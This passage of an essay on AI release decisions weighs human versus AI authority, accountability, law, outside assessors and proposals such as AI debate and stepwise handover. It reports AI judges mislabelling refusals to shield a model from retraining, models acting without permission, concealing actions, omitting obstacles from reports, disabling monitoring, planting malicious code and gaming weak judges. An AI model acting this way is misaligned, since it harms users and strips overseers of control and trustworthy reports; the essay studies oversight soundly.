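| Counts omissions too | 80 | 8% | Hold back |

The rubric determines whether the release goes ahead here, although nobody has changed the limit. Asking the grader for probabilities wouldn't help, because they would be estimates of how likely each transcript is to meet the rubric's definition of deception. A person who sets the 5 per cent limit without reading the rubric has therefore only partly decided how much risk is acceptable.

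In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas limits how values may influence scientists' conclusions. She distinguishes a direct role, in which values serve as reasons for a conclusion, from an indirect role, in which they help determine how much evidence is enough. Values play an indirect role when graders are instructed to flag doubtful cases because a miss would be harmful. The Claude judges that called a refusal compliant to protect the model from retraining gave values a direct role, because they changed a factual answer to get the outcome they preferred. An executive who wants doubtful cases passed so that a launch can go ahead makes the same mistake.

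People can decide what counts as deception and how to treat doubtful cases, and an AI grader can apply their decision to all 1,000 transcripts, so people don't have to grade every one. But an AI may also draft or revise the rubric, and a small change in wording could change the verdict on 60 transcripts. Whoever sets the acceptable risk should decide whether to approve each change after seeing how many verdicts it would alter.

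### The argument for people, and three objections

The argument that people must set the threshold is based on who has the right to set it, not on who would set it best. A release imposes risk on people who had no part in the decision, and the right to impose that risk must come from them or their legitimate representatives. Nobody has given that right to an AI system, so for now people have to set the threshold.

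People can't check a threshold for acceptable risk against an outcome, as they can check a forecast. If questions of value have correct answers, a sufficiently wise AI might find the right threshold, but others would still need some way to tell that it had.

There are too few release decisions to test the objection that asking people is a formality because an AI could predict what they would decide. In the closest test, by Baig and colleagues, the best model correctly predicted safety researchers' choices between proposals 60 per cent of the time. People's decisions may also depend on the AI they consult, as the experts' did in the farming trial, in which case an AI that predicted those decisions correctly would partly be predicting another AI's influence.

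Even with perfect predictions of the risk threshold each person would set, someone would still have to choose how to combine them. Suppose five people would set thresholds of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent. A model with an estimated risk of 0.5 per cent would pass if the limit were their average, 2.2 per cent, but fail if it were their median, 0.1 per cent. Three of the five would vote against releasing it. Choosing between the average and the median is a value judgement about how much weight to give the person who tolerates the most risk.

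A stronger objection is that an AI might represent the affected public better than a company's executives do. Executives gain from a release, and the public did not choose them. An AI could interview thousands of people in many countries and report where they disagree. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls it "negligent and naive" to rely on any private company to decide whether each new model is safe enough.

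This objection is right about executives, but it doesn't justify giving the authority to an AI. The company would probably choose the model, write its instructions and decide which members of the public it consulted. People who thought the AI had misrepresented them would have no way to remove it. Jackson proposes that governments assess models and decide whether companies may release them, which would keep the decision with people but move it outside the company.

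Governments have already begun to influence releases. In June, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what risks its citizens should bear. Its claim is weaker for people in other countries, but models can harm them too. For example, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for medical data. An AI could help by collecting the views of people who have no vote, as long as the officials who set the threshold must explain any departure from those views.

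The third objection is that competition changes the thresholds people set. Suppose B is 1, L is 99, and a company believes that rivals will soon release similar models, so 90 per cent of the harm would happen anyway. It counts only the remaining 10 per cent, so L falls to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1 to 9.2 per cent. If every company reasons this way, they all release models that each would have considered too dangerous without competitors.

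That reasoning contains a mistake. If rivals would cause 90 per cent of the harm anyway, they would probably provide much of the benefit too. If they would provide 90 per cent of the benefit, B falls to 0.1 and the threshold returns to 1 per cent. Competition raises the threshold only when a company discounts the harm more than the benefit, which it is likely to do if it counts its own revenue as the benefit.

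Market share would not affect the decisions of an AI reviewer with a fixed threshold, but the company could change the reviewer's instructions. Publishing the threshold before testing would give much the same protection, whether a person or software applied it, because outsiders would notice a change. The company would still be under pressure to change it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI proposes a series of shared thresholds, at each of which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more capable models. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal doesn't specify where the threshold would be or how a company would pass.

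Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rivals, but that consensus might be difficult. OpenAI has also called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. An agreement would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a strict threshold, but the companies that negotiated it would still not represent the people exposed to the risk.

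### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 despite competition, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 28 September 2026). The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had regressed from its predecessor in two areas and was not reliable enough to release.

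One of these areas was deception. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without getting permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model has concealed. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

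GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. GPT-6.1 therefore regressed in an area where OpenAI had just reported progress.

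But GPT-6 Astra was not a safe standard of comparison. Jackson notes that on the day OpenAI's decision became public, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. Comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether behaviour has become worse, but not whether the predecessor's behaviour was acceptable.

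OpenAI's public explanation establishes that test results fell short of a company standard and that the company acted on them. It doesn't reveal how far short they fell, whether OpenAI had written the standard down before the tests, or who made the final decision. It also doesn't reveal whether anyone estimated the probability of serious harm or compared it with the benefits of release. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" is consistent with two kinds of decision. The standard may have been a fixed score that software could have applied, in which case people made the value judgement when they chose the score. Or Jain and her colleagues may have made that judgement after seeing the results, by deciding that a mixed set of results wasn't good enough.

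The company's motives are also hard to separate. Jackson points out that the decision came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Investors had also been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, although some critics were likely to call the announcement a publicity stunt. But NPR reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to release the model and political reasons to hold it back. The case shows that a company can put safety results ahead of a planned launch, but not that it would do so without public scrutiny.

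Holding the model back may also have given up less benefit than the simple threshold implies. NPR described the decision as a delay, while Zeff described it as scrapping the release. Both are partly right, because OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 but planned to build later versions on the same base model. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after the decision. If a model brings a benefit of 1 over a year of use, a seven-week wait gives up about 13 per cent of that benefit. If the wait also removes the danger, the risk threshold for immediate release falls to about 13 per cent of its original level. With L at 99, it falls from 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. A risk estimate of 0.5 per cent would then justify waiting, though it would justify release if the only alternative were never releasing the model.

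OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because it was dishonest about its actions, but the models it released afterward also had a problem with candor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported their work. The two decisions may still be consistent, since the later fault may have been smaller and OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

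Mowshowitz objects even to the similar scores. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improve, so he thinks a model that only matches its predecessor is falling behind. OpenAI's results give this some support, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Limits on how often a model misbehaves may therefore need to be stricter for more capable models. OpenAI could show whether it kept to the same standard by publishing the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, along with the limit it had set for each.

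## Who answers for a release decision

Much of the case for keeping authorisation with people depends on having someone who can explain the decision to anyone it harms. When OpenAI explained why it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not name the person who made the final decision, which mattered little because the company had not released the model. If it had released the model and serious harm had followed, the victims would have wanted to know who approved it and why.

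### Accountability, cause, liability and blame

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between a decision-maker and a forum, such as a court or a board, that can ask questions and pass judgement. An executive who explains a release only to colleagues who cannot object is therefore barely accountable.

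Suppose a company releases a model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. An engineer had set the time limit in a cyber test too low, which made the model look weak. The engineer has some *causal responsibility*, because the mistake contributed to the harm. The company may have *liability*, a legal duty to compensate the hospital. The executive who authorised the release is *accountable* for it. *Blame*, the judgement that somebody acted wrongly, could fall on any of them as well as on the criminal.

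An executive can be accountable without deserving blame. If a company is right to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, about one such release in a thousand will still cause that harm. The executive would owe the victims an explanation even if the decision was sound.

### Why an AI system can't answer

The argument for a human decision-maker has three premises. First, somebody must answer for a release. Second, an AI system can't do so, because nobody can meaningfully sanction it and its explanations bind no one. Third, it is unfair to make people answer for a decision they neither understood nor controlled. If all three are true, people must have the power to authorise the release and understand the case well enough to decide for themselves.

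A release exposes people to a danger they did not choose, so the company owes them its reasons and somebody needs to answer for the decision. A more practical argument is that people take more care when they expect to be questioned, but the 1998 cockpit study gave this only weak support.

Responding to consequences is different from answering for a decision. Some AI models do respond to consequences. In experiments by Lynch and colleagues, AI judges changed their labels when a truthful one would affect how future models were trained. But a model has no savings from which to compensate a victim and no career to lose, and its developer may replace it before anyone asks about the decision. A model can write a fluent explanation, but its promise to a regulator that a safeguard will stay in place commits nobody until a person or company adopts it. A legislature could give AI systems assets to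 forfeit, but somebody, probably the developer, would have to provide the money.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. Learning machines change their behaviour in ways their makers and operators can't predict, so when one does harm, there may be nobody who meets those conditions. Matthias called this a *responsibility gap* and thought traditional ideas of responsibility could not close it.

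The responsibility gap is narrower for a release than for a model's individual actions. An executive may be unable to predict what a model will say to a particular user, but knows the model is unpredictable and can decide whether to release it. An AI reviewer can widen the gap again if the evidence that the risk is low comes from an analysis nobody at the company can follow, because the executive then doesn't understand the basis for the release. But an executive who could have investigated and chose not to is still responsible for that choice, so the gap covers only what nobody could reasonably have found out.

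### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in which the nearest human operator was blamed for the failure of a whole system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in these accidents the operator absorbed the blame, which protected the technology and the organisations behind it.

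During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open. A control room light showed only that the system had sent a command to close it, so the operators didn't realise it was still open. Early accounts blamed them. Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised.

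A release officer could end up in the same position. A dashboard might show every required evaluation as complete when one of them failed to run properly. If the model then causes harm, investigators will easily find the officer's signature but have more trouble finding out who designed the dashboard or set a launch date that left two days for the review.

The officer who decides on a release needs time, access to the raw evidence, and the power to order a new test or refuse the release. The people who choose what evidence the officer sees should also answer for that choice. Otherwise, if the officer is misled, the company can dismiss them without changing how the evidence is selected.

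### Formal and real authority

Even a diligent officer may gradually stop making the decision. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal has formal authority and an agent can propose a project, but either may fail to learn which project is best. A principal who learns this chooses the project, while one who doesn't approves what an informed agent proposes, as long as their interests overlap enough.

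If E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is, the agent has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose an executive understands 20 per cent of cases well enough to decide independently, and an AI reviewer can make a recommendation in 95 per cent. The AI then settles 76 per cent of the decisions (0.80 × 0.95), although the executive signs them all.

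The model also shows why this tends to get worse as the AI improves. Let B be what the principal gains from the best project, and αB the average gain from the agent's favourite. The benefit of being informed, before counting the effort it takes, is

B × (1 − αe).

When α is 0.9, raising e from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts this benefit from 0.55B to about 0.15B. A busy executive would then have good reason to investigate less, and could lose most of their real authority without any change to the company's rules.

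That calculation depends on α, which measures how closely the agent's interests match the principal's. Nobody can take that match for granted in a safety review, because the review is partly meant to check whether AI systems share the company's aims. If α is really 0.5, investigating is worth about 0.53B, more than three times as much as the executive thought. Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision discourages agents from looking for good projects, which gives principals a reason to supervise less. This matters with human staff but probably much less with an AI reviewer.

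Executives can't check everything and have always relied on specialists. It is reasonable to expect whoever authorises a release to be able to say, without the AI's help, which finding is the strongest reason against it and what result would have changed their mind. This is harder when knowledge is scattered across teams. If Constantin is right that no single team at OpenAI has an overall view of the risks, somebody has to put that view together before anyone can answer for the whole decision.

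### Whether company liability is enough

One objection is that none of this requires a human judge. A company that has to pay for the harm its models do has a reason to be careful, whether a person or a program approves the release. Victims can claim compensation without proving which employee made the mistake. Holding the company liable also avoids what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one seems responsible for it.

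Liability works well for ordinary harms, though money can't reverse a death. It works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and the company is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $5 billion. That loss may be even lower if victims can't prove that the model made a difference.

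These limits alone don't show that a human judge is necessary, since an executive can pay far less than a company. A human judge is useful because a regulator or board can demand an explanation from them both before and after the release, and they can lose their job if the explanation is poor.

A better version of the objection is that a person could answer for the choice to let an AI decide, as the head of a railway answers for its automatic signals without approving each train. That is reasonable where records of millions of journeys justify trusting the signals. An executive who handed releases to an AI reviewer today would have no comparable record, because major releases are few and the models keep changing. Accountability therefore requires a person to answer either for the release or for delegating it, and delegating becomes easier to defend as evidence about the reviewer accumulates.

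### Whether the signature comes too late

Critics of human sign-off say it hides a decision that others have already made. By the time an officer sees the case, the company may have announced a launch date and an AI may have selected the evidence. In the farming trial, experts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a person has looked at the AI's work.

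The objection is right about many signatures, but not all. People at OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1, and Anthropic's chief executive paused general releases. But the number of refusals doesn't show how often a signature matters. An officer who never refuses may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or may have standards so well known that staff fix weak proposals before submitting them. Planting flawed proposals, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would distinguish the two.

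Involving the officer before testing starts would help more than adding another signature at the end, because no AI has yet made a recommendation that the officer could simply approve. An officer who writes the release conditions at that stage has real influence over the outcome, even if software later checks most of them.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the four main legal texts reserves the decision to release a frontier model to a person.

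Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest in its language. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. But high-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring or policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. General-purpose models have their own chapter of the Act, and judging whether a model is safe to release is not a listed high-risk use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

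In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) doubt that awareness is the right target. They argue that the Act puts the duty to make people aware mainly on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect this duty to be hard to enforce. An on-screen warning might satisfy it, although the research described earlier suggests that a warning would change little.

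When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, Article 14 also bars anyone from acting on the match until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for releases, barring a company from deploying a model until two named people have independently confirmed the safety case.

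The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers frontier models. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks meet those criteria. They also assign responsibility for managing and overseeing the risks at different levels of the company, including the board. The code therefore makes people responsible for the process but does not specify who or what decides whether a given model passes.

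California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company could comply while giving an AI the final decision, as long as it described this arrangement truthfully.

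New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law because of amendments the governor agreed with the legislature before signing it in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators originally passed would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but it would not have required any of them to approve each release.

Ordinary company law does more to keep people in charge. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both incorporated in Delaware, where every director must be a natural person, so an AI system can't join the board. Directors can still delegate release decisions, and the law protects them when they rely in good faith on suitable experts. It is unclear whether that protection would cover reliance on an AI.

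Two bills before the US Congress would give officials emergency powers over companies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give these powers to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Either bill could let an official stop a dangerous model, but companies would still make ordinary release decisions.

### Decisions that companies would not delegate

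Companies could reserve decisions for people without waiting for a law. Pistillo and colleagues propose that each company publish a list of *non-delegable decisions*, which it commits to leaving to people however capable its AI becomes. Their examples include deploying a model inside or outside the company, approving an expensive training run, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and shutting agents down. The company would also report how it ensures that people form their own judgement on these decisions, and describe every case in which an AI agent made one anyway.

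Such breaches are a realistic concern. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, which would breach a rule that only people may weaken oversight. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, set up a voluntary system for disclosing worrying behaviour, which the company could use to report breaches. But OpenAI decides what to include, and it can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

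The list of decisions reserved for humans would need careful wording. If a company reserves only training runs above a certain cost, an agent could start ten cheaper ones. If it reserves "deployment", an agent might treat a wider internal trial as research. A rule based on the total effect of related actions would be harder to evade, but someone would have to decide which actions were related.

Companies may also resist the delay. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. That is a good reason not to reserve thousands of everyday research decisions for people, but a weak reason not to reserve release decisions. If a company makes 20 major releases a year and a person spends two days on each, the reviews take 40 days of one person's time a year.

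### Outside assessors and what they may publish

A company that publishes such a list is still reporting on itself, so Pistillo and colleagues want independent organisations or government assessors to check the disclosures. Their employer, Apollo Research, does this kind of assessment and could benefit from the recommendation. But accountability needs a forum whose members know enough to ask good questions, and most of the public can't inspect a model or its training records.

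Companies have usually controlled what outsiders could say. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post, as METR disclosed at the top. In September, OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a release decision was badly reasoned, because the public may need to know that while the model is in use.

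That same month, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

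Transluce has published its terms in detail, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's. They give the assessors more freedom than METR had in June.

| Assessor | What OpenAI can restrict | What the assessor can still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| METR, June 2026 | The whole post, which needed OpenAI's approval | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Transluce, six weeks from December 2026 | Intellectual property and other non-public information; any result about models used only inside OpenAI | What access it requested and received; whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
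| Apollo Research, four months | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable; information from staff that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions or a refusal to confirm something limit its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce also can't publish results about OpenAI's internal models. This is a serious limit, because the public would learn nothing from Transluce about models that OpenAI uses but never releases.

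The right to describe restrictions helps readers judge how far to trust a review's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that unless otherwise noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can trust those conclusions more, even though they can't see everything. By contrast, Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in METR's later assessment of AI research at Anthropic. A planned check on how much computing power went to safety was also dropped partway through.

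Access to staff has also been disputed. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

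The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and said that discussions were continuing. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Outsiders can't tell which account of the negotiations is right. They know about the dispute only because Apollo was free to discuss the limits placed on it, which METR's terms in June might not have allowed.

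Even full access wouldn't guarantee that anyone acted on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a release, but they require a complete, unredacted report to go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. The committee will then have a source of information that OpenAI's management did not write, and its members won't be able to claim they were unaware of a warning in that report if they let a release go ahead.

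## Proposals that put AI reviewers in charge of the safety case

A board committee that receives a warning has to weigh it against the developer's own argument that the model is safe, which safety engineers call a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), industries such as nuclear power and carmaking have relied on safety cases for more than fifty years, and people still do most of the reviewing.

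A safety case for an AI model leads to an overall assessment of how likely the model is to cause serious harm. Four proposals would give AI reviewers a larger role in making that assessment.

| Proposal | What AI does | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Lists flaws in an argument that a person also reads | Checking the objections, weighing them and reaching the verdict |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides | Picking the winner |
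| Recursive reward modelling | Helpers trained on easy judgements assist people with harder ones | The easiest judgements, then an assisted judgement at each harder level |
| Stepwise handover | Each trusted model assesses its successor | Checking the first model, then less at every step |

### AI critique of an argument that a person reads

The developer gives an AI reviewer the safety case and its supporting evidence, and instructs it to find flaws. The AI returns a list of objections. A person who has also read the case checks each objection, decides which ones matter and reaches the verdict. Anthropic already publishes Claude's review of its Risk Report, so this proposal is the closest to current practice.

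A good critic has to look beyond the test results, because a safety case can have gaps even when every result is correct. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the case. They found that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the claim was that the model lacked dangerous internal capabilities. The case also left unclear which decisions it supported, and it relied on weak assumptions about how well human oversight would work.

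Some of the largest studies of AI critics come from scientific publishing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. All three AI reviewers did better than the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure, and about a quarter of the issues came up only in the AI reviews. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their criticisms, compared with 3 per cent for pairs of people, so a second AI critic adds less than a second person would. The AI reviewers were also too critical of minor issues and did poorly with long material spread over several files, which is a problem for reviewing safety cases.

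*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found a similar weakness at a large AI conference, where the AI had difficulty telling which problems were important. In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers still preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

The person's main remaining job is therefore to separate important objections from trivial ones, and the AI critique can influence how they do it. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a paper using the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence that a shared critique makes reviewers agree more, but in a safety review the developer may most need to hear from the person who would have given the 3.

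### Debate between two AIs

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, such as whether a model would try to disable its monitoring. They exchange arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. A judge who knows less than either of them then picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, so the honest side would tend to win. The judge has to follow the arguments but doesn't have to do the underlying analysis.

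Experiments up to 2024 gave mixed results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive ones came from tests in which the judge could not see the source material. In a safety review, the judge can usually open the evidence but can't read or understand all of it, so those results may only partly apply.

The latest test with human judges is more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for the five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, each defending one of two statements in three turns of about 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

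Judges picked the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an assigned answer, did not improve, with accuracy going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Combining the votes of several judges who had read a debate, weighted by their confidence, worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

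Individual judges were still not much better than chance after a debate, since guessing between two statements is right half the time. The reported percentages also imply that the debate group had only about 90 judges and the adviser group about 80, which is too few to rule out luck as the cause of the gap in their final scores.

AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human oversight, but less so for fully automated oversight. However, GPT-5.2 was more accurate before the debate than people were after it, perhaps because it already knew many of the facts. A safety review needs debate most for questions that nobody can yet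 answer, but the experiment couldn't include any because the researchers needed known answers to score the judges.

A single independent critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model answer coding and logic problems and defend its answers, while a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker AI judge then decided whether each answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, and accepting a wrong answer is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety review. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

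In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge often summarised the critic's claims without checking them. A developer could test for both problems before relying on a debate, although the first test requires questions with known answers.

Debate can also make it harder for a model to learn to fool its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 per cent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent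 of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can keep a critic from explaining a point clearly, which would be a serious handicap in an argument about a whole safety case.

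Debate is one form of *scalable oversight*, the term for methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using such a protocol in production.

### Recursive reward modelling

A reward model predicts how a person would rate a piece of work. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses such models to train AI helpers that assist people with increasingly difficult judgements. In a safety review, people might first rate something simple, such as whether a test ran properly, and the developer would train a helper on their ratings. People would then use that helper to rate something harder, such as whether a group of tests supports a claim about cyber risk, and the developer would train the next helper on those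 ratings. Eventually people would rate whole safety assessments, and the developer could train an AI reviewer on those ratings.

A person still gives ratings at every level, but near the top they rely on helpers for most of what they know about the case. Mistakes can also accumulate. If the ratings at each of five levels are right 95 per cent of the time, and a mistake at any level spoils the result, the final assessment is sound only about 77 per cent of the time (0.95^5).

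There is little evidence for the full method. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling against debate for agents in real use. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests a related idea, in which one critic reviews an answer, another reviews the critique, and so on. This helped people judge work by other people and by AI, possibly because comparing two critiques is easier than judging an answer from scratch. The paper recommends training AI critics further so that their results come closer to those with people.

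### Step-by-step handover

In a stepwise handover, people eventually have very little to do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan before criticising it. People first establish that an initial model, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers then study Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. At first, people set the direction of the research and put the assessment together. Later the AIs do both, and people evaluate the results much as a funder evaluates the work it has paid for.

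The plan relies on each model being only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can still assess it, and on mistakes not accumulating from one handover to the next.

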